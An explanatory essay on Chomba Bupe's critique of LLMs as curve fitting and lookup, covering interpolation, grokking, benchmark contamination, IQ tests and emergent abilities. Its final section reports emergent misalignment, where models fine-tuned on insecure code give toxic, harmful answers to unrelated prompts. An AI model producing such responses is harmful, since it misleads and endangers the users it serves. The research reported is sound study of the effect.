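# Chomba Bupe on benchmark contamination, emergent abilities and reasoning models

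## Who Chomba Bupe is and why he calls machine learning curve fitting

Chomba Bupe, who describes himself on X as a technology entrepreneur, is a critic of the claims that AI companies make for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. He argues that these models fit curves to their training data and answer by looking up or blending what they have seen, so he considers high test scores and apparent reasoning weak evidence of intelligence. He publishes mainly on X, and in a thread of 1 January 2025 he mentions a background in engineering. Thread Reader, a site that archives X threads, keeps the openings of many that he wrote between February 2024 and January 2026. Earlier, he answered questions about machine learning on the website Quora. In one answer, *Unsolved Problems in Machine Learning*, he recalls setting out to build a machine that "sees",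 finding vision much harder than he had expected, and narrowing the project to a small, manageable niche.

### How a language model learns

An LLM is a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training begins with random parameters. The training program gives the network a passage from the training data, compares its prediction with the actual next token, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Developers then usually train the model further so that it follows instructions.

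A low error on the training data proves little, because a network with enough parameters can memorize its examples. Researchers therefore hold some examples back as test data. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score and compare models. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is an old and simple benchmark. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, used 50,000 of its images for training and 10,000 for testing.

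Bupe was already wary of such scores when he wrote on Quora. He considered MNIST, which researchers regarded as solved, a toy problem compared with the variety of digits in the real world. He took the same view of algorithms that beat humans on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. He also pointed out that object detection mostly meant drawing a flat box around an object, even though real objects have three-dimensional poses.

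### From fitting a function to filling the gaps

In a thread of 7 May 2024, Bupe set out the premise behind his later arguments, that machine-learning models fit a function to data. A function is any rule that assigns an output to each input. For an LLM, the input is the text so far and the output is the list of probabilities for the next token. Bupe builds on this premise in his objection to giving LLMs IQ tests, his idea of "implicit programming" through the choice of training data, and his distinction between solving and learning.

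Few people dispute that curve fitting describes how models are trained, but there is disagreement over what follows from that. Bupe was not the first to use the description. AI Singapore's *AI and Curve Fitting* quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who called deep learning "a curve-fitting exercise, albeit complex and nontrivial". In an interview with Leah Hoffmann, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus likewise described neural networks, as people usually use them, as function approximators.

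In a thread of 12 January 2026, Bupe then argued that infinitely many functions fit the same points, so the data alone can't determine the values between them. He says that models fill these gaps by assuming smoothness, so that similar inputs get similar outputs. Estimating values between known points is called interpolation, which Bupe wrote "is not intelligence."

A small example shows the mathematical part of this. The data are the squares of the ten numbers 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The function x² fits them all, and so does x² + c·cos(10πx) for any value of c, because the cosine is zero at each of the ten points. At x = 0.5 the first function gives 0.25 and the second, with c = 1, gives −0.75, so the data don't determine which function is correct.

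Large networks have the same freedom. Windows on Theory's *Puzzles of modern machine learning* (2019) describes how to find parameters that fit a training set perfectly but do worse than a coin toss on new examples, by training on the real examples together with a much larger batch of wrongly labelled ones, so that 95% of the labels are noise. Ordinary training does not find such parameters, so the training procedure itself favours some functions over others. Bupe's argument holds only if that preference is for smoothness and nothing more.

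### What the universal approximation theorem covers

In a thread of 24 April 2024, Bupe discussed the universal approximation theorem, which people often cite as proof of how much neural networks can learn. *The Universal Approximation Theorem* sets out the 1989 version, which concerns networks with a single hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between input and output. Given enough units, such a network can approximate, as closely as one likes, any continuous function on the unit hypercube, the box in which every input lies between 0 and 1. Bupe argued that the theorem guarantees nothing outside the sampled region.

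He is right about that, as the proof in one dimension shows. The lecture notes *Universal Approximation Theorem* use units that switch from 0 to 1 when the input passes a threshold. Adding and subtracting these units produces a staircase, which can follow any continuous curve closely if it has enough narrow steps. No units switch beyond the last threshold, so the staircase stays flat from there on, whatever the true curve does.

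In *the extrapolation problem*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant objected that if a network can approximate any function, then with the right weights it can approximate the function that extrapolates correctly. Another replied that the theorem has to hold for all possible functions, whereas extrapolating means picking one of them. Both points are sound. Suitable weights may well exist, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that training on a limited sample will find them.

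Practical results also support Bupe here. *Function Extrapolation with Neural Networks and Its Application for Manifolds* (2024) notes that networks are remarkably good at approximation, but that similarly promising results for extrapolation had yet to appear. Researchers have been discussing failures on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data, since at least 1992.

### The lookup table

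Bupe made this argument most vividly on 6 April 2024, when he said that with unlimited data, every learning algorithm reduces to lookup. If a table already held every possible question and its answer, there would be nothing left to work out.

A small example, with numbers that are not Bupe's, shows what such a table can do. The table divides the interval from 0 to 1 into ten equal bins and stores the square of each bin's midpoint. Its answer for x² is the entry for the bin nearest to x. For x = 0.52, the bin runs from 0.5 to 0.6 and its midpoint is 0.55, so the table gives 0.3025. The true answer is 0.2704. For x = 2, the nearest bin is the last one, with midpoint 0.95, so the table gives 0.9025 when the answer should be 4.

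More data cures only the first of these errors. With a thousand bins the largest error inside the interval falls from about 0.1 to about 0.001, yet at x = 2 the table still answers 0.999. Other ways of fitting the ten original points behave differently:

| Method | Answer at x = 0.52 | Answer at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True value of x² | 0.2704 | 4 |
| Table with ten bins | 0.3025 | 0.9025 |
| Table with a thousand bins | 0.2709 | 0.9990 |
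| Straight lines through the ten midpoints, the last one extended | 0.2725 | 2.7925 |
| Best-fitting quadratic through the ten midpoints | 0.2704 | 4 |

The last row is a problem for Bupe's view. Fitting a quadratic (a formula of the form ax² + bx + c) to ten points is literally curve fitting, yet it gets x = 2 exactly right because the true rule has the same form. If the data had come from a cosine, the same method would have failed badly outside the interval. So fitting a function does not by itself limit a method to interpolation. How well a fit extrapolates depends on which functions the method can express and which of them it is biased toward.

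The claim about unlimited data also needs care, because real training sets are so far from unlimited. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁹⁴ passages of twenty tokens. Most are gibberish, but no training set could cover even the sensible ones, and an LLM that answers a new question must be doing more with its stored material than finding an exact match.

That something could still be modest. *Fitting Elephants* (2021) studies a procedure that keeps all its training examples and answers with a weighted average of the nearest ones. The procedure reproduces every noisy training point exactly, yet with enough data it generalizes as well as any method can. Blending neighbours is therefore enough for excellent scores on test data that resemble the training data. This supports Bupe's argument, since a high score on such data cannot rule out lookup and blending. It also means that "mere"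 interpolation can perform very well.

### Whether new inputs lie between old ones

The idea of interpolation as filling gaps comes from one dimension, where a new point usually has a known point on either side. Balestriero and colleagues argue that this idea doesn't hold for real data. They call a prediction interpolation only if the new input lies in the convex hull of the training set, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the points. On a line, the hull runs from the lowest point to the highest. In a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

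As dimensions are added, a sample needs far more points before its hull is likely to contain a new one. If points are spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point will almost certainly fall outside the hull unless the sample has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points. This result is exact only as d grows without limit, but applying it at d = 100 gives a threshold of some 11 trillion points, and even a small MNIST image has 784 dimensions, one per pixel.

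The same thing happens with the numbers a trained network computes from an image before classifying it. Balestriero and colleagues passed ImageNet pictures through a standard image network and kept a random selection of the 512 numbers it produced for each. With ten of these numbers, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share dropped to 26% with twenty numbers and 1% with thirty. They concluded that deployed models are nearly always extrapolating, and that extrapolation in this sense is a poor indicator of how well a model will perform.

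Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but rejects the conclusion. If inputs vary along a single line, and two artificial neurons each respond most strongly at a different place on it, plotting the activity of one neuron against the other turns the line into a curve. A point between two training points on the original line now lies off the straight segment that joins them, so it counts as extrapolation, although the problem has not changed.

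To find the simpler underlying space, he trained a second network to compress the activity of a 128-neuron layer into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Eight numbers, or even four, were enough to preserve the original accuracy on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. In that compressed space, the great majority of test images did lie inside the training hull. He also found that the network was more likely to classify a test image correctly if it was closer to the training images, and that this relationship was stronger for better networks.

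The first of these findings depends on the choice of space. Balestriero and colleagues had already warned that compressing data can make it look like interpolation when it isn't. They took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies between the others, and found that eight common methods for drawing such data in two dimensions all hid that fact. The finding about closeness does not depend on hulls, and it is nearer to what Bupe means. He does not appear to have responded to either paper, but his argument about smoothness requires only that a model's answers depend on resemblance to stored examples. The high-dimension objection refutes the literal claim that new inputs lie between old ones, but not the claim about resemblance. Bonnasse-Gahot's results support the latter for small image classifiers, though neither paper tested an LLM.

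### Grokking

An effect called grokking is better evidence against the word "only". Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on small datasets generated by an exact rule. In some runs, a network learned its training examples while doing no better than chance on held-out ones. After much more training, its held-out score rose to perfect. Smaller datasets required more training to reach this point.

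Addition on a clock face shows why resemblance is a poor explanation for such a result. Seven hours after eight o'clock is three o'clock. If the network receives each hour as an arbitrary symbol, "seven" is no closer to "eight" than to "two", so a table of stored answers for some pairs of hours provides no basis for more than a guess about the others. A network that fills in every missing answer correctly has learned the structure of the operation, even though it began by memorizing.

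In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) trace grokking to the size of the network's weights. Many settings with large weights fit the training data, but test error is lowest at an intermediate size. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its examples early and generalize only once its weights have shrunk. Using this explanation, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from the rule-based tasks where it had first appeared.

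In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) then found grokking in other methods, including linear regression, the textbook case of fitting a line to data. They suggest that grokking may occur wherever the search for a solution is guided by complexity as well as error. Such a search favors simple functions, and on some tasks the simplest function that fits the data is the true rule.

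Bupe is not on record as discussing grokking. It is consistent with the first half of his premise, because a network that groks is still fitting a function, just as linear regression is. The second half isn't true in general, because fitting can produce a rule that no blend of neighbouring examples would give. The networks were tiny, though, and the held-out questions came from the same closed set of problems as the training questions. Answering them correctly is like getting x = 0.52 exactly right, which doesn't show what the network would do at x = 2.

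## Whether test scores measure memory or ability

In a thread of 4 February 2025, Bupe applied his idea of lookup to IQ tests. People had begun giving LLMs the puzzles that psychologists use on humans and reporting the results as IQ scores. Bupe compared a model taking such a test to a search engine that has already indexed the answers. Set out step by step, his argument runs:

1. The training data contain many of the test's questions, along with their answers.
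2. The model looks up the answers it has seen and guesses the rest.
3. A search engine could earn a high score in the same way, and nobody would call it intelligent.
4. The model's score is therefore no evidence of intelligence.

He proposed comparing each model with a lookup baseline, the score that a plain search over the training data would get on the same test if it guessed whenever it found nothing. He complained that outsiders can't make this comparison because they can't see the training data.

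### Contamination, inflation and lookup

Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers, exact or reworded, in a model's training data. The argument about IQ tests conflates three claims: that contamination exists, that it inflates scores, and that scores come entirely from lookup. An example with invented numbers shows how they differ.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four choices each, and 300 of them were in the training data. A model that only looked up memorized answers would get those 300 right and guess a quarter of the other 700 correctly, for a total of 475. Now suppose another model answers 95% of the seen questions and 60% of the unseen ones correctly, for a total of 285 + 420 = 705. If it had answered 60% of all the questions correctly, it would have scored 600, so contamination has inflated its result by 10.5 percentage points. But it still scores 23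 points higher than the lookup model, so lookup alone cannot explain its result.

That surplus must come from the unseen questions, since no model can get more than all 300 of the seen ones right. Beating the baseline is therefore good evidence of something beyond lookup, but falling short of it proves much less. A model that gets 45% right on both seen and unseen questions scores 450, below the baseline, even though it does far better than chance on the unseen ones. Where researchers can sort the questions into seen and unseen, accuracy on the unseen ones is the more informative number.

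### Exact and reworded copies

Researchers can check for contamination directly only if a developer publishes its training data, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its Olmo models. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and nearly all its later training data for exact copies of test items and for "semantic duplicates". They count a training item as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second, however different the wording. They call training on such items soft contamination.

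To find duplicates, they used a neural network that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which is similar for texts with similar content. An LLM then judged whether the closest matches were duplicates. It found at least one duplicate for 75.9% of the problems in CodeForces, a benchmark of programming-contest tasks, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. In a hand-checked sample, the LLM wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. Even a low error rate matters because each problem had up to 500 candidates, and one flagged candidate was enough to count the problem as duplicated. A second, stronger LLM therefore rechecked the flagged pairs, and the reported shares depend heavily on that recheck.

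Developers usually clean their data by searching for strings that also occur in a benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published filters of this kind on the duplicates they had found, and no single filter removed more than 6.5%. Together, the filters caught 10.87% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.57% of the MBPP pairs.

At least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic grids, appeared word for word in the data for Olmo 3's last training stage. The Olmo team has since fixed the error. The model's reported ZebraLogic score had already risen from 18% to 28.4% in a stage without copies, and it then reached 32.9% in the stage with them. Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the first rise to better logical reasoning and the second probably to the copies. A lookup table of the leaked answers would have scored at least 49.5%, so the model made poor use of them. This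 may be partly because the last stage used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers but does not normally show it a solution to copy.

### How much contamination adds

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split 250 puzzles from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories, in half. They wrote four reworded duplicates of each puzzle in one half and mixed them into a training set of 10,000 examples. That matched their estimate of the natural rate, about four duplicates of a given test item per 10,000 examples. They trained three models of seven to nine billion parameters on this mixture, and trained the same models on clean data for comparison.

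After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher than the clean ones on the other half of the puzzles, which had no duplicates in the mixture. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes.

Strict lookup cannot raise scores on puzzles whose answers were never in the data, so the models must have learned something about how this family of puzzles works. Spiesberger and colleagues call it "shallow generalization" when such gains extend to the rest of a benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Their evidence that the gains stop there is weaker. The benchmark related to MuSR is a set of detective stories. Olmo 3 scored about 28% on it, and guessing gets 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. In a separate experiment, duplicates of MBPP problems also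 raised the score on HumanEval, another coding benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

Given these results, the 300 seen questions in the worked example could also have raised the model's accuracy on the other 700. If so, the 10.5 points understate the inflation, and the 60% on unseen questions does not reflect general ability alone.

Mathis (2025), in *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs for Mathematical Benchmarks*, studied contamination from ordinary pretraining. He assembled MathCONTA, a set of 100 mathematical problems. Half came, with their solutions, from a collection of web pages on which all four of his main test models had trained. The other half were problems he wrote himself or took from German books that are not online or from competitions held after 2024. The models solved 28% of the seen problems and 20% of the new ones. Each model did better on the seen half, by 6 to 12 points,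 but none of these gaps was statistically significant.

With only fifty problems in each group, a real gap of eight points could easily fail to reach statistical significance, so Mathis has not shown that contamination is harmless. His results are stronger evidence against the idea that the models only look up memorized solutions. The training data contained a valid solution to every seen problem, yet the models failed on 72% of them, and they solved a fifth of the unseen problems. On the hardest problems, they scored close to zero whether or not the solution had been in the data. Mathis concludes that contamination is unlikely to be the main cause of recent progress in mathematics. However, he tested only four small models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and did not test the reasoning models that brought the largest gains.

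### Detecting contamination from outside

Most companies do not publish their training data, which Bupe complained about. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial workaround called CoDeC, which needs only the probabilities that a model assigns to a text.

For each item x in a benchmark, CoDeC records the average log-probability of the item's tokens. It then places another item from the same benchmark in front of x and measures again. If the benchmark is new to the model, the extra item usually helps, because it gives away the style and format. If the model has memorized the benchmark, the extra item adds nothing and tends to disrupt recall. The contamination score is the share of items for which the difference

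Δ(x) = log-probability with the extra item − log-probability without it

is negative. If the extra item makes 850 out of 1,000 questions less probable, the score is 85%. Zawalski and colleagues treat anything above 80% as a red flag.

They tested CoDeC on 13 models with known training data. In 99.9% of comparisons, a dataset from the training data scored higher than an unseen one. The best of three older methods reached 89.6%. They also applied CoDeC to more than 40 recent models on widely used benchmarks. Most scored well below the red-flag range, and the largest models generally scored very low, though a few models stood out on particular benchmarks.

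Training on material closely related to a benchmark also raises the score, so a high score does not prove that the benchmark itself was in the training data. The method scores a whole dataset at once, so a low score does not rule out the leak of a few questions. Detection is much harder for single questions. When Mathis tried six other methods on MathCONTA, the best classified 56% of the problems correctly across his four models, compared with 50% for random guessing.

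### SWE-bench Verified

A laboratory can also look for leaks by prompting models to reproduce benchmark material. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks. In each, a model must fix a real bug in public Python software, and hidden tests check the fix. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had its model GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task, over 15 turns of conversation. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or the exact wording of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

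OpenAI also shows how such memories can raise a model's score. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The hidden tests for one task required an "edit_only" parameter that the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included this parameter and correctly linked it to a later version of the software.

So contamination affected models from three leading companies, and in at least one case it probably helped. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much it inflated scores overall. If memory explained all 31 near-impossible successes, they would account for 6.2 points of GPT-5.2's score, and memory may have helped on easier tasks too. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because it believed that progress increasingly reflected how much of the test was in a model's training data.

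### Fresh and private questions

New questions kept off the internet test Bupe's argument most directly, because a model that only looks up answers should do no better than chance on them. Maxim Lott of the website TrackingAI tried this with IQ puzzles. According to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*, OpenAI's o1 answered 25 of the 35 questions on the public Mensa Norway test, and it still scored well ahead of the other models on new questions that Lott then wrote and kept offline.

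CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reports that o3, o1's successor, scored 136 on the public test and 116 on TrackingAI's offline one. On the usual IQ scale, 116 would put a person ahead of about 86% of the population. The 20-point drop would be expected if exposure to the public test had inflated the higher score, although the two tests may also differ in difficulty. Even so, looking up answers and guessing should produce a score far below 116 on unpublished questions.

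Scores have continued to climb. Jaš (2025), in *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, found a pronounced upward trend across the public and offline tests together. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reports that a later OpenAI model scored 150 on the public test. But IQ puzzles draw on a fairly small stock of patterns, so a model could learn the patterns from published puzzles and apply them to new ones. That would be shallow generalization, more than lookup but less than the general ability an IQ score is supposed to indicate in people.

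Bupe's conclusion can also hold without his premise about lookup. A University of Sydney (2026) article argues that such a test measures something real in humans but only test performance in an AI system. On that view, even an uncontaminated score of 116 would not show human-like intelligence. This objection concerns what the tests are valid for, so keeping the questions private does not answer it.

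*How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark*, a workshop abstract, points out that private benchmarks require everyone to trust one organization, and that developers can still tune their models to the test by submitting answers repeatedly. It suggests publishing questions that have several correct answers but marking only one, picked at random, as right. If every question has two equally good answers, even a perfect solver should average 50%, so a score well above that points to contamination.

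Another option is to write questions that a search cannot easily answer. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) present one such test, Humanity's Last Exam, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. This approach keeps the lookup baseline low at first, but the baseline can rise once questions and answers circulate online.

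Fresh questions can still be flawed. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, and the best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Some of these tasks rejected correct solutions and others accepted incomplete ones, so scores could be too low or too high even without contamination.

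### Whether anyone could run the lookup baseline

Bupe's baseline is feasible for a model with open training data. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight high-end graphics processors to compute embeddings for 260 gigabytes of text. That was a 1% sample of the pretraining data, so the full set would take roughly a hundred times as long, or about 1,600 processor-days. This is expensive for a small research group, but a large company could easily afford it. A search for exact copies would take far less computation. A company with secret data could run the search and publish only the score, though outsiders would then have to trust the company.

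Deciding what counts as lookup is harder. In the worked example, the search recognized only exact copies and scored 475. Suppose another 400 questions have reworded duplicates in the training data. A search that also recognizes these would answer 700 questions correctly and gain 75 more by guessing on the remaining 300, for a total of 775. The same model's score of 705 would then be below the lookup score instead of above it.

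Such a search would have to be remarkably good at matching problems that share a method but little wording, and it would then have to adapt the stored solution to the new details. Doing both is much of what people mean by ability. In the CodeForces search, the single closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the problems. Finding duplicates for 75.9% required an LLM to pick them out of hundreds of candidates.

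A fair baseline would therefore be a simple search program, fixed in advance, that returns the stored answer unchanged. It could have one score for exact copies and another for the closest match by embedding. If "lookup" covers any answer whose method could be learned from the training data, the baseline no longer describes what a simple search can do. Every MBPP problem had a duplicate in Olmo 3's data, so lookup in this widest sense would score 100%. But before any extra training, Olmo 3 solved only 46.4% of the problems in the half that Spiesberger and colleagues held out.

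## Whether abilities emerge or are put there by the training data

The lookup baseline concerns answers to particular questions, but Bupe has also made a related argument about whole abilities. In a thread of 28 September 2025, he argued that the people who select and prepare training data are implicit programmers, who give an LLM most of the abilities that people call emergent through their choice of data. People often say that abilities such as translating and summarizing emerged because nobody writes code that tells the model how to do them. Bupe conceded that a few things may emerge.

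Good evidence supports the premise that training data shape abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM beat chance while two larger models, LaMDA and GPT-3, scored close to chance. The paper suggests better training data, with more code and more languages, as one possible reason. In *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*, Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues trained 36 small models on simplified text and found that they became better at tasks without examples in the prompt.

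The word "programmers" is harder to defend, because a programmer usually knows what each instruction is for. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it trained its model DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. A person reading five tokens a second without a break would need about 94,000 years to read them all. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2022 remark that researchers now train on "mostly unedited scrapes of the internet". Curators choose sources and filters, but they can't pick each passage for what a model will learn from it.

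### Before and after human feedback

People choose a model's behaviour more deliberately in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples or ratings. In a thread of 27 March 2024, Bupe pointed out that LLMs perform poorly before developers fine-tune them on human feedback. Wei and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters that, after this step, human raters scored above much larger models.

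However, a low score before fine-tuning does not prove that a model lacks the ability. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested base models, which have only been pretrained. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks when given only the question. The same model averaged 0.0% when the questions were placed in the dialogue template that DeepSeek had used, so the format alone made the difference. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had pretrained it on questions joined to their answers, which would be a good example of implicit programming.

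### Three meanings of "emergent"

In its loosest sense, an emergent ability is one that nobody explicitly programmed. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) note in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, that people often apply the word to everything a model picks up while learning to predict text. Almost everything an LLM does is emergent in this sense. Bupe doesn't dispute that nobody programmed these abilities, but does dispute that this makes them surprising.

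Wei and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The score stays near chance up to some model size and then climbs steeply, so nobody could have predicted the climb from the smaller models alone.

Bupe denies that most of these abilities arose from something other than the training data. Whether they appeared suddenly is a separate question. According to Wei and colleagues, PaLM needed both its training data and 62 billion parameters to answer questions in Persian. This ability appeared abruptly with scale and still depended on the data, so Bupe could accept that it appeared abruptly without giving up his claim.

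Wei and colleagues wrote that the tasks were "not explicitly included in pre-training", but they left the comparison with similar training data to future work. Spiesberger and colleagues later found reworded duplicates in Olmo 3's data, which shows how risky it is to assume that tasks are absent from the training data.

### How a steady gain can look like a jump

In the best-known academic critique, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that many sudden jumps in ability come from the way researchers score the answers.

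Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If it gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, its chance of success is p¹⁰. The table shows how that chance changes as p rises by equal amounts.

| Accuracy per step | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| 0.65 | 0.013 | 3.5 |
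| 0.80 | 0.107 | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.599 | 0.5 |

As per-step accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the chance of success jumps from about 0.11 to about 0.60, although the number of wrong steps falls by 1.5, as before. A small test exaggerates the jump, because a model with a per-step accuracy of 0.50 would score zero on 100 such tasks about nine times in ten and would seem to lack the ability.

Published scores can fit this pattern. Berti and colleagues cite models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters that got 1%, 8% and 80% of three-digit additions right. If every answer had three digits and errors were independent, the models would have got about 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right, a much steadier climb.

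Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on whole answers jumped as the models got larger, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. With a larger test set, even the smallest model beat chance on whole answers. They also examined the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a suite of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of these appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They also created "emergent" abilities in image networks by counting a reconstructed picture as a success only if its error fell below a cutoff.

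Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Someone who needs the correct sum will also care about the all-or-nothing score. Schaeffer and colleagues say they have not ruled out emergent abilities in LLMs. Even if their critique were right about every jump, it would not show where an ability came from, so it does not directly support Bupe.

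### Tracing abilities to in-context learning

Lu and colleagues (2024) addressed Bupe's question more directly. They suspected that many seemingly separate abilities came from in-context learning, a model's capacity to pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu's team tested models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks and separated the effect of examples in the prompt from the effects of instruction tuning and chain-of-thought prompting.

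Without examples, the models did only marginally better than guessing on all but two tasks. One tested knowledge of Hinduism and the other tested the grammar of nonsense words. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu's team as concluding that the supposed emergent abilities result from in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge.

This leaves far fewer abilities unexplained, but in-context learning is still one of them. Wei and colleagues mention research that links it to features of the pretraining text, such as coherence over long passages and many rare categories. That would trace it to the data, as Bupe would expect, but it is much less likely that anyone included those features to teach it. The models studied are also old by now, and Berti and colleagues doubt that the results carry over to reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

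### What later work has added

Some jumps in performance remain when the metric is changed. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested three models throughout training on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and C-Eval, a similar exam. Scores improved abruptly once the pretraining loss, the model's error in predicting text, fell below a threshold. The same thing happened when they measured the probability the model assigned to the correct option, which can change gradually.

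Chance in training explains part of the disagreement. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao and colleagues trained at least 200 small networks at each size on tasks such as counting, varying the random seed that sets the starting parameters. Near the size where a jump occurred, the runs split into a group that failed and a group that succeeded, even under a continuous metric. The probability of success rose steadily with size, but a single series of models can still show a sudden jump.

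That may be why the results of large surveys differ from those of individual experiments. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) examined two collections of public models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any benchmark. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), from October, still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

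Two other results in the survey by Berti and colleagues are more relevant to Bupe's argument. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Below a critical share of the mixture, a model memorized almost none of the biographies, even when each fact had appeared thousands of times. That threshold depended on the model's size. So a model may fail to learn facts that a curator has included in its training data.

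Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) are closer to Bupe's position. They distinguish between systems whose complex behaviour arises from simple parts following simple rules and systems that have learned from complex inputs, as LLMs have. They don't accept impressive output as evidence of emergence in LLMs, because so much structure goes into them. They ask for evidence that the model has organized itself internally around a simpler description that explains the behaviour. Such evidence would count against plain lookup, though the model could still have built this internal organization from its data.

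### Self-checking in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Behaviour that nobody selected training data to produce is a harder test of Bupe's claim. He is not known to have discussed either of the next two cases, so what follows applies his general argument to them.

DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025, from DeepSeek-V3-Base with reinforcement learning. It rewarded the model only for correct final answers and for following the required format for its reasoning and answer. At this stage, it used no worked solutions for the model to imitate and no human ratings. The model still began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

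*DeepSeek-R1* presents this as reasoning that developed on its own, but its appendix contains evidence for Bupe's view. The pretraining data included a lot of mathematics and code, so the base model had already been trained on many examples of written reasoning. DeepSeek-AI adds that some web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models.

Liu and colleagues then gave the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, 500 mathematics problems and found that it already produced phrases such as "Aha" and "wait" and proposed to verify its work. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) also cites cases of self-reflection at the very start of reinforcement learning. Self-reflection was therefore present before the reinforcement learning that was supposed to have created it.

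Reinforcement learning made self-checking more frequent, although Liu and colleagues found that answers with more of it were not necessarily more accurate. The 62-point rise on AIME is harder to credit to data curators. The base model could already produce some correct solutions, and the rewards made those more common. People chose the rewards, so one could also call this implicit programming, though not through the choice of text.

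### Misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning

Betley and colleagues (2025) found a more surprising effect, now known as emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that they fine-tuned models on code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and otherwise harmful responses to ordinary prompts unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not arise when the researchers used secure code, or insecure code presented as educational.

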